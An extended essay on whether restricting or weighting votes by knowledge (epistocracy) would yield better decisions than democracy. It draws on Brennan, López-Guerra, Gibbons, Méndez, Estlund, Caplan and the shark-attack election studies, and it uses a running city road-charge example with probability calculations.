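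Brennan's list also includes the enfranchisement lottery, which the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra devised. *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* (López-Guerra 2021) describes two stages. Before each election, a random draw excludes everyone except a sample of "pre-voters". The pre-voters must then complete a process that teaches them about the options on the ballot, perhaps through small-group discussion, before they can vote. The sample starts with the same make-up as the whole electorate, so López-Guerra expects it to vote the same way, apart from any changes due to what its members learn.

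The sample would have to be large. If 51 per cent of the city supports the charge, a random sample of 1,000 people would contain a majority against it about a quarter of the time, even before anyone had been taught anything. A sample of 10,000 would do so about 2 per cent of the time, but the city would then have to teach 10,000 people.

In an earlier paper, *The enfranchisement lottery*, López-Guerra judged universal suffrage better than the lottery on balance, because people are more likely to see its elections as fair, which helps keep a country stable. He now calls the lottery "undefeated", meaning that no other voting system clearly beats it where the case for it is strongest. He leaves open who would decide what the voters need to know, a question Ruth also faces when she writes her test.

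### An agreed body of knowledge

Brennan wants voters to know some social science, and he thinks parts of it are settled. He says economists on the left and the right agree that countries should trade freely and avoid price controls. Reiss answers that, at best, only mainstream economists agree on this. Ha-Joon Chang argues that nearly all of today's rich countries became rich with the help of tariffs and subsidies. Joan Robinson thought that free trade with England had destroyed a promising textile industry in Portugal.

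Economists also disagree about the minimum wage, which is a form of price control. David Card and Alan Krueger found that employment in New Jersey had, if anything, risen after the state raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania didn't. Paul Krugman concludes from this and later studies that there is no evidence that raising the minimum wage reduces employment, at least when it is as low as it is in America. David Neumark and William Wascher reviewed a wider range of research and concluded that minimum wages reduce employment among people with few skills. An examiner who put this question on a test for voters would have to treat one of these views as the correct answer.

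Reiss thinks such disputes are normal, because most established findings in social science are what he calls feeble facts. They are true of a particular time and place, by a particular measure, compared with a particular alternative, and given certain value judgements. Policy needs robust facts, which stay true when some of those things change. Ruth could establish that a charge in another city cut traffic by some amount in its first year, but her voters need to know whether road charges cut traffic in general, which is harder to establish.

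Reiss also denies that anyone has superior political judgement. A pilot and her passengers agree that the plane should land safely, but citizens disagree about how to weigh equality against freedom, or wealth against security. He also cites Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study, in which 284 experts made roughly 28,000 predictions about political and economic events. The experts often did only slightly better than chance, and specialists did no better than attentive newspaper readers. Brennan objects that Tetlock chose hard questions and compared the experts with Berkeley undergraduates, who are not typical voters. Reiss replies that comparing experts with clever students is a good way to isolate the effect of specialist knowledge.

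That reply is fair, but it does little to weaken Ruth's argument. She wants to separate informed residents from uninformed ones, and Tetlock's study didn't test people who pay no attention to politics. If attentive newspaper readers do as well as specialists, she might say that her test requires about the right amount of knowledge.

Adam Gibbons answers Reiss more directly in *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that all social science is controversial. He argues that we could still tell which voters know more about politics, because much of what voters need to know isn't social science. The rest consists of what he calls basic political facts, such as how institutions work, what candidates propose, what the law already says and how the government spends its money. Experts agree on these facts, they don't depend on disputed moral views, and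 anyone can look them up.

Some of these facts are trivia, such as the name of the twenty-fourth American president. But a voter who doesn't know which party passed a law may blame the wrong party, and a voter who overestimates spending on some programme may want to cut it for that reason. Gibbons therefore proposes a "minimal epistocracy", which would use an exam, extra votes or a simulation but rely only on basic political facts.

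This seems a good answer to Reiss. Ruth could ask what the charge would cost, when it would apply, who would be exempt and where the money would go, and Ines and Paul would accept the same answers. They might still disagree about which questions to include, even if every question had an undisputed answer. Suppose 100,000 residents are evenly split over the charge. Supporters tend to know more about the city budget, so 60 per cent of them would pass a test on it, compared with 40 per cent of opponents. Opponents tend to know more about when the first bus runs and what the hospital charges for parking, so the pass rates would be reversed on a test about those things. The first test would produce an electorate 60 per cent in favour of the charge, and the second an electorate 60 per cent against it.

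Whoever writes the test can therefore influence the result without marking any answer unfairly. In *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, a later reply to a critic, Gibbons (2022) calls protecting epistocratic institutions from such manipulation a "tremendously difficult problem". Ruth might let each side write half the questions. That would be fairer, but she would be choosing questions to keep the two sides balanced, and she would still need a reason to think that people who can answer them vote better.

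### Does passing the test make someone a better voter?

Gibbons argues only that an examiner can find out who knows more. He leaves the question of whether those people make better decisions to empirical research.

Brennan has compared his proposed exam to a driving test, but a driving examiner watches the candidate drive, and everyone agrees on basic standards of good driving. Méndez (2021), in *An Epistemic Problem for Epistocracy*, points out that an exam on civics or economics measures information, not a reliable ability to choose well. To measure that ability, examiners would have to watch people vote many times and know which choices were good. She cites Hélène Landemore's observation that it's hard to think of a good measure of political competence that isn't just a measure of information.

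People can sometimes see that a vote was a mistake without agreeing about policy. If Ines wants the charge repealed but confuses two names and votes for the councillor who plans to double it, Paul can agree that she voted badly by her own standards. Gibbons relies on cases like this when he argues that ignorant voters end up with policies they didn't want. These cases are good evidence under the evidence constraint, since nobody has to decide whether the charge is fair. But they show only that knowledge helps people vote for what they want. This gives the city a reason to help Ines get the names right. If the city takes away her vote, her wishes have no effect on the result, which is worse by the same standard. The simulated oracle does better than exclusion, because it is at least meant to work out what she would have chosen.

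Even if people who pass the test vote better on average, excluding the others may not help. Take again the 10,001 independent voters with an average competence of 0.51, whose majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Suppose 5,001 of them pass and are each right with probability 0.512, while those who fail are each right with probability 0.508. If only those who pass can vote, the majority is right about 96 per cent of the time. The voters who fail are still better than chance, and losing their votes lowers the majority's accuracy more than the higher average competence raises it.

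Halving the electorate improves decisions only if it raises the average voter's advantage over a coin toss by a factor of more than √2. In this case, the voters who pass would need a competence above about 0.514. Exclusion would help slightly if their competence were 0.515 but do harm if it were 0.512. Ruth would therefore have to know how much better her voters are to within a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody can measure competence about fairness that precisely. These figures assume that voters judge independently. If they don't, Ruth would also need to know how much the voters in each group tend to make the same mistakes.

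### Biases that travel with education

David Estlund's demographic objection, which *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* discusses at length, is that a better-informed electorate might decide worse. Educated people may disproportionately have other characteristics that damage their judgement. Access to education depends partly on race and class, and formerly depended on gender. Educated voters may sincerely try to treat everyone's interests fairly and still misjudge them, because they don't know what other people's lives are like.

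The pattern behind the objection is well documented in the United States, where black and Hispanic respondents score lower than white ones on tests of political knowledge, and women score lower than men. Part of the reason is unequal access to the schools and workplaces where people pick up such knowledge. A better test might narrow the gaps, but *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* casts doubt on this, because the researchers who wrote the existing tests were already alert to disadvantage. Brennan accepts that disadvantaged groups would unavoidably be excluded at higher rates. Coaching might widen the disparity, because wealthier people could more easily pay for lessons.

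An epistocrat can try to correct the sample. In the example above, night workers were a fifth of the city but only a ninth of those who passed, so Ruth could give their votes extra weight. Estlund replies that the corrected group may still have some distorting characteristic that goes with education. Perhaps the night workers who pass are mostly senior staff who live near the hospital and walk to work. They would support the charge more than other night workers do because they wouldn't pay it, and giving their votes extra weight would make the error larger. The simulated oracle has the same weakness, since it would use their opinions to estimate what the porters would think if they knew more.

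Ruth could correct for this too if she thought to ask how people travelled to work. But there may be other such characteristics that nobody has thought of. The lottery has an advantage here because a large random sample will include roughly the right share of people with any characteristic, including characteristics nobody has measured. It would lose some of that advantage if busy people dropped out before the lessons ended, or if the lessons introduced a bias.

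Estlund's objection is hard to answer or support because it appeals to characteristics that nobody may be able to identify. The people who turn out for Marta's referendum may have hidden biases too. The objection gives the city a reason to doubt that Ruth's electorate would decide better, but it doesn't show that her electorate would decide worse.

Some epistocrats might accept unequal representation temporarily, until education is more equal. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* replies that the people with the vote would then have less reason to make education equal. Opponents of educational tests for voters made this argument in the United States after the abolition of slavery. They warned that a state with such a test could keep its black citizens out of power simply by failing to educate them.

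### When knowledgeable people are biased

In *Against Epistocracy*, Paul Gunn links political knowledge to dogmatism, as Friedman does, and several psychological studies support them. In one that Gibbons describes, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave people a seventeen-question test of general political knowledge, with questions such as what proportion of Congress it takes to override a president's veto. They then divided the participants at the median score. The more knowledgeable half were more likely to seek out arguments that supported their views, and they spent more time and effort attacking arguments that didn't. Their opinions also moved further apart.

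Other researchers have found similar biases using shorter tests. Ozan Kuru, Josh Pasek and Michael Traugott asked five multiple-choice questions about recent news and found that people who knew more were more partisan in their reasoning about opinion polls. Federico Vegetti and Moreno Mancosu asked a sample of Italians three questions, two about who held high office and one about the number of deputies in the lower house. The better-informed Italians were more partisan in their reasoning about news items, but were less easily misled by false claims about people's character.

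Gibbons thinks critics overstate these findings. Knowledge may not cause the bias, since people who already care strongly about politics have more reason both to learn about it and to defend their side. Ignorant voters are not fair-minded either. Taber and Lodge found that the least knowledgeable third and the middle third held views about as extreme as the most knowledgeable third did. Taber and Lodge suggest that people who know little are less biased when they evaluate arguments because they have less motivation and ability to defend their opinions.

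He also points out that a median split counts half the participants as knowledgeable, whereas a veto council would admit only people with considerable expertise in a field such as economics or sociology. These experts might reason differently, though he concedes there is little evidence either way. But this reply is hard to reconcile with his answer to Reiss. Minimal epistocracy avoids controversy by asking simple factual questions, the same kind these studies used to identify knowledgeable people. A harder test might select less biased voters, but it would have to include the social science that Reiss says is disputed.

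The same studies are relevant to the convergence constraint. Suppose 5,000 people pass Ruth's test and vote 55 to 45 per cent for the charge, a margin of 500 votes. If each voter independently has even a 51 per cent chance of being right, that margin multiplies the odds that the charge is the right choice by nearly 500 million. The knowledgeable voters on the losing side should then change their minds almost at once. If they don't, and their disagreement is reasonable, they evidently don't regard one another as such reliable judges. Ruth could say that they are too partisan to see the evidence, but that would mean her test fails to exclude the sort of voter it was meant to exclude.

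The first of Gibbons's two remedies is to select for rationality as well as knowledge. A city could use short tests of reasoning, such as puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, but Dan Kahan's work suggests that people who do well on them may be more biased about politics. Examiners could test rationality more accurately by seeing whether people revise their views when they meet good evidence against them, or by asking them to state the best case for the other side. Testing a whole electorate this way would take far too long. At two hours per resident, a hundred examiners would need about a year to assess 100,000 people. Gibbons thinks such tests would be practical for a small veto council, and that pre-voters chosen by lottery could be screened in a similar way.

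Asking Ines to explain Paul's case for the charge seems fair to both of them. It is harder to judge whether she has revised her opinion enough. In his defence of knowledgeable voters, Gibbons says that open-mindedness isn't always good, because we don't want people to give up true beliefs when they meet weak or misleading evidence. So if Ines reads a study in favour of the charge and doesn't change her mind, an examiner needs a view about the study, and perhaps about the charge, before calling her irrational.

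The other remedy is to rely on what Gibbons calls conservative epistocratic institutions, which already have a good record. He cites Garett Jones's evidence that independent central banks do better than politically controlled ones on inflation and other measures, and that appointed city treasurers manage money better than elected ones. Gibbons doesn't vouch for this evidence. If it's sound, it supports Owen's position more than Ruth's, because none of these institutions takes the vote away from adults who know too little. Britain, New Zealand and Ireland have used some form of plural voting, but Gibbons thinks those schemes were too different from modern proposals to be much evidence about how those would work.

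### What the excluded know

People are often not the best judges of their own interests, although many democrats argue that they are. They underestimate risks to themselves, give too much weight to the present, and talk themselves out of goals they are too weak-willed to pursue. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* offers a more modest "necessary interlocutor" principle, which says that others may sometimes judge a person's interests better than she does, but only after discussing them with her.

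One reason is that Ines knows things about her circumstances that others don't, such as whether she feels safe waiting for a bus at five in the morning. Another is that she knows her own attitudes, which can determine whether a policy works. A doctor may know the best treatment for a patient, but it won't help if the patient avoids the clinic because he is afraid of needles.

The principle requires people to listen to Ines, which they could do without giving her a vote. Mill thought that people who couldn't read should still take part in public debate, and Ruth could hold a public meeting for everyone who failed her test. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* answers that voters would have less reason to attend, since they could win without persuading anyone there. The city's official label of incompetence might also lead voters to take the speakers less seriously, and might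 even lead the speakers to doubt themselves. A man who failed because he didn't know how the council worked might understand wages and prices very well, but other people might discount what he said about those too.

Comfortable people may also prefer not to know about injustice. In an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, one player chose how much money she and a second player would receive. When players could see both amounts, many accepted slightly less so that the other person got much more. When the other person's amount was hidden, more players took the larger sum for themselves, although they could have revealed the hidden amount for free by clicking a button. Most of those who chose selfishly had left it hidden. A knowledge test wouldn't detect this habit, because people can correctly answer questions about an injustice and still avoid thinking about it when they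 vote.

The experiment doesn't show that privileged people do this more than others. That claim depends on the further argument that they have more to avoid, since facing the facts might threaten their idea of themselves as decent people. The argument is plausible, but it also applies to many voters in Marta's referendum.

Méndez makes a related argument about what she calls the information gap. She accepts that many people know what they want but choose the wrong policies to get it. She thinks an informed elite might be better at choosing a policy's content but would know less about how other people want the government to carry it out. People learn this from daily life, and an elite lives differently. So if competence means having the relevant information, an electorate restricted to that elite is incompetent too.

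Gibbons doubts that this information matters so much. Carrying out a policy successfully also takes a lot of factual knowledge, which uninformed voters lack, and the benefits of a better-informed electorate might outweigh the loss. Most people would pass an easy exam, so the voters might not be a narrow elite. Plural voting excludes no one, and the lottery chooses people at random.

In *The Severity of the Information Gap Problem for Epistocracy*, Méndez (2023) replies with the example of Transantiago, a bus system that Chile introduced in its capital in 2007. The planners didn't know enough about which routes passengers used and needed, and the authorities later had to change the system. Passengers could have told the planners this without knowing any political facts. She adds that every form of epistocracy gives uninformed people less influence, even if it lets them vote.

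Transantiago is good evidence that planners need to consult passengers, and people can accept it whatever their politics. But Chile had universal suffrage in 2007, and the planners still didn't find out which buses passengers needed. A ballot conveys very little about bus routes, and Ruth could learn more by surveying everyone who travels into the city. Méndez herself recommends better channels of information, such as participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. The example supports that recommendation better than it supports equal votes.

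### Do opponents of exclusion meet the same demands?

Most of these objections give reasons to doubt Ruth's claim that her electorate would decide better. A critic can raise them without saying what the right decision is. But anyone who claims that including everyone leads to better decisions is also comparing the reliability of two electorates, and so needs the evidence that Ruth lacks.

*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* aims to strengthen existing arguments and leaves it to Landemore to argue that inclusive discussion leads to better decisions. Landemore's case relies on the theorem about diverse problem-solvers, and Marta would still have to show that its conditions hold in her city.

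Some criticisms of privileged voters could pass the evidence constraint. Suppose a survey found that residents who passed Ruth's test thought 2,000 people drove to night shifts, when the true figure was 9,000. Paul would have to admit that these voters had misunderstood what the charge would do. But if they knew the figure and still voted for the charge, a critic who accused them of ignoring an injustice would be assuming that the charge was unjust, which is what Ines and Paul disagree about.

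The convergence constraint applies to the critics too. Suppose Marta claims that open referendums are highly reliable, and the city holds one on whether to adopt Ruth's test. If the test loses, Marta should expect Ruth to conclude that it was probably a bad idea. But if the test wins, Marta has to treat the result as strong evidence that the city should stop holding open referendums.

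## Do the same problems limit the claim that democracies decide badly?

Owen and Ruth each want to change who decides, so each has to show that the people they propose would decide better than the city's voters. Victor, a retired councillor who has watched the city's referendums for thirty years, says that they go badly. He doesn't propose anyone else to decide, so his position looks easier to defend than theirs, but his claim could mean several things.

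He might mean that referendums do worse than chance, which on a question with two options puts *r* below one half. He might mean that they do no better than chance, in which case *r* is one half and a coin toss would be just as accurate. Or he might mean that they do worse than a rival he can name, such as Owen's panel. That last claim could be true of a very good procedure. A referendum that is right 80 per cent of the time is worse than a panel that is right 85 per cent, but few people would say that the referendum decides badly.

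### Should the winners change their minds?

Suppose Victor thinks referendums do far worse than chance and puts *r* at 0.1. The road charge passes. By Bayes' rule, Ines's confidence in the charge should fall from 0.20 to about 0.03. Paul's should fall from 0.80 to about 0.31, so he should now think the charge is probably a mistake, even though his side won.

| Reliability *r* | Ines, starting at 0.20 | Paul, starting at 0.80 |
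|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When there are two options, a referendum's result is uninformative only if its reliability is exactly one half. A reliability of 0.1 is as informative as one of 0.9, because the city could hold a referendum and enact whichever option lost. That procedure would be right nine times in ten, as long as voters didn't learn of it and change how they voted. Victor's claim therefore implies that a highly reliable procedure exists, so he faces the same difficulty Marta faced when she claimed a reliability of 0.9 for ordinary referendums. If reasonable people knew that he was right, the winners of each referendum would start campaigning for repeal, which they seldom do.

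Victor can reply that voters don't know how bad they are. This reply hurts his case less than it would hurt Marta's, because he isn't asking anyone to accept a result. But it doesn't excuse Victor or anyone he persuades. Suppose he is 80 per cent confident that the city should build a new library, and the voters approve it. If he believes that *r* is 0.1, he should conclude that the library is probably a mistake. A critic who takes every vote he loses as proof that voters decide badly, and every vote he wins as a rare exception, is judging voters by whether they agree with him.

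This problem doesn't affect the milder claims. At *r* = 0.45, the vote lowers Ines's and Paul's confidence by only three percentage points each, and at *r* = 0.5 they disagree exactly as before. If Victor says only that referendums do worse than a rival such as the panel, the constraint applies to each figure separately. He can easily put the referendum at 0.5 and the panel at 0.6, but if he puts the panel at 0.95, he has to explain why so many informed people would still disagree with it.

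Mild pessimism about voters is harder to maintain, however. If Victor thinks that the average voter is slightly less likely than a coin flip to be right, then by the jury theorem he must also accept that a large majority is almost always wrong, unless he adds that voters tend to make the same mistakes or do better on some questions than on others. Marta uses the same qualifications to avoid claiming that majorities are almost always right.

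### When there are more than two options

The parity between optimists and pessimists weakens when voters have more choices. Suppose the ballot offers no charge, a £5 charge and a £15 charge, and a resident thinks each is equally likely to be right. The £5 charge wins. If *r* is 0.9, she should be 90 per cent confident that it is right. If *r* is 0.1, and the voters' mistakes fall equally on the two wrong options, her confidence in the £5 charge should drop to 10 per cent, but her confidence in each of the others should rise only to 45 per cent. She has learned that the city probably made a mistake, but not whether it should have chosen no charge or the £15 charge.

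Strong pessimism therefore leaves more room for disagreement than strong optimism does. After the vote, Ines might say that the charge should be nothing and Paul that it should be £15, and Victor's view of referendums would give neither of them a reason to change their mind. The winners also have less reason to change theirs. Someone who began 80 per cent confident in the £5 charge, with the rest split evenly between the alternatives, should fall to 47 per cent, so it would still be her favourite. With only two options, she would have fallen to 31 per cent.

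The number of options also affects what counts as doing badly. If the city chooses among ten possible charges, a random draw is right one time in ten. Victor's 0.1 would then be no worse than chance, and the result should not change the view of anyone who thinks the voters' errors fall equally on the other nine. So "voters usually get it wrong" can be a severe criticism or a mild one, depending on the number of options. Having more options also makes Victor's claim less useful in practice, since a city that distrusts its voters' choice among ten charges still has nine others to consider.

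### What economists believe and what the public believes

Victor has only his own impressions, but other pessimists have data. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters make systematic mistakes about economics. He thinks they underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, measure prosperity by employment instead of production, and believe the economy is in worse shape than it is.

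His main evidence is a survey of 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists. In a column for Econlib, he reports that the two groups differed systematically on 33 of the survey's 37 questions. For example, 89 per cent of the economists attributed the 1996 rise in petrol prices to supply and demand, compared with 26 per cent of the public. Most of the public thought that jobs going overseas were a major problem for the economy, while most of the economists thought they were no problem at all.

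In *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (2002), Caplan tested whether economists disagree with the public because their high incomes and secure jobs bias them, and he rejected this explanation. Rich and poor members of the public tended to agree with each other and disagree with the economists, and adjusting for income and job security closed less than 20 per cent of the typical gap. Adjusting for political views made the gap slightly wider. This is good evidence against distrusting economists for self-interest or political bias, but it doesn't show that the economists are right. Caplan admits in his column that the analysis assumes their expertise, and the economists whom Reiss cites against free trade would reject that assumption.

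Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales 2013) compared a panel of 41 economists at leading universities with surveys of about 1,000 American households. On 19 policy questions, the share who agreed differed by 35 percentage points on average. The gap was still 30 points for Democrats with some trust in markets, whose general outlook resembled the economists'. For example, 92 per cent of the economists but only 23 per cent of the public thought a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars.

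They then told a new sample of the public that nearly all economic experts agreed about the carbon tax, and support rose to just 26 per cent. When they said the same about the claim that stock prices are hard to predict, agreement fell from 55 to 42 per cent. If the public thought economists were highly reliable on these questions, its views should have moved much closer to theirs. The researchers found that some of this resistance may come from distrust of the government rather than stubbornness. They asked people who preferred the car rules whether they would change their minds if the government promised to return the money through lower taxes. Only 17 per cent would, and about half of the others said they didn't trust the government to do it. The economists probably assumed that the government would return the money, and someone who doubts this hasn't misunderstood the economics.

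The economists' agreement also depended on the question. While 92 per cent thought that the American stimulus of 2009 had reduced unemployment, only 53 per cent thought that its benefits would exceed its costs. Some of that drop reflects uncertainty about the facts, since a third of them had no firm view. But weighing benefits against costs also means deciding how much a job matters relative to a dollar of public debt, and economists who make the same forecasts can disagree about that. The public gave nearly the same answer to both questions, with 46 and 43 per cent agreeing. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that ordinary people may have read the first question as asking whether the stimulus was worthwhile.

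A smaller study a decade later, Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ on big policy questions?*, found an average gap of 25 points. Among members of the public with an opinion, 80 per cent favoured banning large companies from charging an "excessive" price during a market shock, compared with 7 per cent of the economists. The two groups almost agreed on securing supplies of semiconductors. The public sample had only 100 people, but the variation between questions is a reason not to treat the public as wrong about economics in general, even by economists' standards.

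### From mistaken beliefs to bad policies

Caplan argues that voters fail by their own standards, so he doesn't have to tell them what they should value. He imagines two candidates who compete by offering different amounts of protection from foreign trade. If voters overestimate the benefits of tariffs, many who would prefer the effects of free trade will vote for protection, and few will make the opposite mistake. The winner will offer more protection than the median voter would want if she understood its effects.

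But to apply the argument, he needs to know what voters would want once they understood. Suppose a tariff saves 2,000 jobs in one town and costs every household $50 a year. Economists can estimate both numbers, and a voter who supports the tariff without knowing its cost may well be making a mistake. But she might learn both numbers and still support it because she thinks the country owes something to the town. An economist who then calls her vote an error is disagreeing with her about fairness.

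Systematic error also requires different arithmetic from Victor's, because voters who lean towards protection are less reliable when free trade is right. Suppose they choose protection 90 per cent of the time when it is the right policy, and 70 per cent of the time when it isn't. If free trade is right in a share *f* of cases, their overall reliability is

*r* = 0.3*f* + 0.9(1 − *f*)

Someone who thinks free trade is right in 80 per cent of cases will put *r* at 0.42, which is worse than chance, while someone who thinks it is right in 20 per cent of cases will put *r* at 0.78. The two agree completely about how voters behave. The first is pessimistic about democracy and the second optimistic because they disagree about trade.

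Neither the free trader nor the protectionist has much trouble with the convergence constraint. When the voters choose protection, the free trader's confidence in free trade should fall from 0.80 to 0.76. Voters choose protection somewhat more often when it is right than when it is wrong, so she can think they are wrong more often than not and still count their choice as slight evidence for protection. But the protectionist can likewise claim a reliability of 0.78 while asking her to lower her confidence by only four points. Systematic bias helps both of them explain why people go on disagreeing, but both still rely on a disputed view of trade to estimate *r*.

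In a policy paper with the same title as his book, Caplan says that the main alternative to majority rule in a democracy is the market, not dictatorship. His evidence about voters therefore covers only one side of the comparison. Even if voters' beliefs about trade are badly mistaken, he still has to show that leaving more decisions to markets would give better results, by a standard that people who distrust markets could accept.

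### What would informed voters want?

Political scientists have tried to estimate, without asking economists, how voters' opinions would change if they knew more. They apply the method behind Brennan's simulated oracle to opinion surveys, adjusting for traits such as income, race and sex. If ignorance only made people's answers more random, giving them more knowledge would hardly change the balance of opinion.

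Opinion often does change in the simulation. Caplan reports estimates by the political scientist Scott Althaus from American election surveys. Respondents preferred strong government to the free market for handling economic problems by 62 to 38 per cent, but the simulated public preferred the market by 53 to 47. A 69–31 majority against a proposal on reducing the deficit became a 52–48 majority in favour, and a 54–46 majority against making abortion available on demand became a 56–44 majority in favour. The simulated public was also less willing to use military force and less keen on prayer in schools.

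These figures measure how opinions differ between people who know more and people who know less. They support the claim that democracies decide badly only if the informed opinions are also better. That is a large assumption about a question like abortion, because knowing how many senators each state has, or who the chief justice is, doesn't tell anyone whether abortion is permissible. People who follow politics may differ on abortion because they have thought harder about moral questions, or because they move in circles where one answer is more popular, which controlling for income, race and sex would account for only partly. An opponent of abortion will prefer the second explanation. If she then cites the result about markets as proof that ignorant voters choose badly, she is picking the results that agree with her.

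Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, treats informed preferences as one of several ways to define people's interests. He quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who describes them as what people would want if they had perfect information, including what they would learn by living with the results of each choice. A quiz on the Supreme Court is a poor measure of that knowledge. Ines would learn more about the road charge by paying it for a year than by memorising the names of nine judges, and so would Paul if he had to pay it while living on her wages.

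Sturgis (2003) compared estimates of this kind with the results of deliberative polling, in which researchers bring a sample of citizens together to learn about an issue and discuss it. The two methods gave broadly similar results for the same people. Knowledge strongly affected individuals' opinions, but the effects largely cancelled out, so the public's overall opinion usually shifted only modestly. On a significant minority of issues, it shifted substantially. Even for someone who accepts informed opinion as the standard, this is evidence that majorities sometimes go wrong and that better information might help, but it gives little reason to think that they do worse than chance.

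### Sharks and the president

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters punished President Woodrow Wilson for the attacks when he ran for re-election. They estimate that he lost about three percentage points of the vote in four counties that depended on beach tourism. If voters blame a president for shark attacks, it's doubtful that elections are a good way to reward competent leaders and remove incompetent ones.

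Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, tested the claim on all 97 fatal attacks recorded in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack lowered the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect they couldn't distinguish from zero. They also reanalysed the New Jersey results in 396 ways, varying, for example, which counties counted as affected and whether to leave one out. The estimated loss was smaller than the original in 91 per cent of these analyses, and statistically insignificant in 74 per cent.

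The evidence from individual towns was weaker still. Achen and Bartels had found a drop of nearly 13 points in the beach towns of one county. Fowler and Hall restored a town they thought the original study had left out by mistake, and the drop shrank to under 6 points. When they included beach towns in all four counties, it disappeared.

In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that they had never expected an ordinary shark attack to affect an election. In 1916 the attacks left three-quarters of the rooms in the shore resorts empty at the height of the season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for failing to solve the problem. Achen and Bartels defended leaving out Essex County, whose Democratic boss had worked against Wilson in the previous election, and objected to counting Hudson County's docks as a beach. They also said that Fowler and Hall had misunderstood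 how the shore towns ran their elections, and that correcting this error restored the effect in those towns.

Achen and Bartels are right that attacks which didn't disrupt anyone's summer are a poor test of their claim. Fowler and Hall's most damaging evidence comes from nearly 600 state elections without a recent fatal attack. They compared coastal and inland counties in these elections and found a difference as large as New Jersey's 32 per cent of the time. Achen and Bartels answer that this proves only that many things influence elections. But if differences of that size are so common, then even if the attacks were certain to cause one, finding it would only about triple the odds in favour of their explanation. That figure is rough, because Fowler and Hall couldn't choose resort counties in every state as carefully as Achen and Bartels did in New Jersey. The dispute continues, and *Beaches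 or Boarding?* (2026) describes recent studies of such "irrelevant events" as reaching contrasting conclusions.

Besides the shark attacks, Achen and Bartels studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century. They found that voters usually punished the party in power for them, though the effect varied greatly.

This research comes closer than the others to meeting the evidence constraint, because Wilson's admirers and critics can agree that he didn't cause the shark attacks. But blaming him may not have been irrational. Fowler and Hall mention the argument that voters can learn about a politician's competence from how he prepares for and responds to a disaster. Even a voter who blamed Wilson for no good reason might still have chosen the better candidate. A critic who says she chose the worse one needs a view about whether Wilson deserved a second term.

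Accidents of this kind also support a milder pessimism than Caplan's, because they hurt good presidents and bad ones alike. Suppose elections would otherwise pick the better candidate 70 per cent of the time, but in one election out of five an irrelevant event decides the result, as if by a coin toss. Elections would then pick the better candidate 66 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66). More such events would bring that figure closer to 50 per cent, but never below it.

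### Errors about plain facts

The pessimist's best evidence concerns facts that nobody disputes. According to Caplan, about half of Americans don't know that each state has two senators, and 40 per cent can't name either of their own. More seriously, the public overestimates the share of the federal budget spent on welfare and foreign aid, and underestimates the share spent on defence and pensions. These errors are systematic, and anyone can look up the true figures.

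Ignorance of this sort is a defect whatever the right policies are. Suppose a voter wants foreign aid to take 5 per cent of the budget and thinks it takes 20 per cent, when it really takes about 1 per cent. If she votes for a candidate who promises to cut it, she votes against what she wants, as Ines did when she confused two councillors' names. Researchers could test how common this mistake is by telling people the real figure and asking again whether they want cuts. Some would still want them, and nobody should count those people as mistaken.

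Not every odd pattern in public opinion is an error of this kind. In 1996 over 80 per cent of Americans said they favoured cuts in government spending, but majorities opposed cutting any of the largest programmes. Caplan concludes that the public wants something for nothing. That may be true of many people, but the figures don't prove it, because the majority's views can look incoherent even when every voter is consistent. If a third of voters would cut only defence, a third only pensions and a third only health care, everyone favours cuts and two-thirds oppose each one.

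Even real mistakes are evidence about a vote's reliability only if they affect its result. The standard argument that they need not is that errors cancel out, which Caplan calls the "Miracle of Aggregation". Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 voters know which option is right and vote for it, while the other 99,000 vote at random. The random votes split almost evenly, so the right option wins about 99.9 per cent of the time. Caplan accepts the logic and gives real examples, such as the 787 people whose guesses of an ox's weight averaged within a pound of the truth.

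But if the other 99,000 lean the wrong way by only 51 to 49, they outvote the informed residents and the right option wins about 0.1 per cent of the time. The budget figures are therefore more worrying than ignorance about senators, because people who think foreign aid is enormous all err in the same direction, whereas a person who has never heard of her senators may guess at random.

Defenders of ordinary voters also point out that people can rely on cues instead of guessing. Ines could follow the advice of the hospital workers' union, which has read the whole proposal, and someone who knows nothing about tariffs can vote for the party that usually shares her concerns. Such cues let people vote as if they knew much more than they do, and a quiz on political facts wouldn't measure this. But voters still have to choose a good source, so they face the novice's problem of picking an expert.

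Cues make cancelling less effective, because errors cancel when people make them independently, and people who follow the same cue make the same errors. If all 99,000 uninformed residents follow one newspaper that is right 70 per cent of the time, the result will be right about 70 per cent of the time, however many of them vote. That is much better than if they had leaned the wrong way, but much worse than if they had guessed at random. Marta and Victor can't tell which comparison applies to the city without knowing how often the newspaper is right, and they have no agreed way to find that out on questions like whether the road charge is fair.

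Parties can also stop voters' mistakes from becoming law. Foreign aid is the one kind of spending that Americans consistently say they want to cut, yet their elected governments have kept funding it. Caplan can explain this, because he allows that politicians have some room to ignore the public where voters don't feel strongly. But the example still shows that surveys of voters' mistaken beliefs don't tell us which bad decisions their governments make. This defence is less useful to Marta, because voters' mistakes would directly affect the result of her referendum.

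## Is there evidence about government that both sides would accept?

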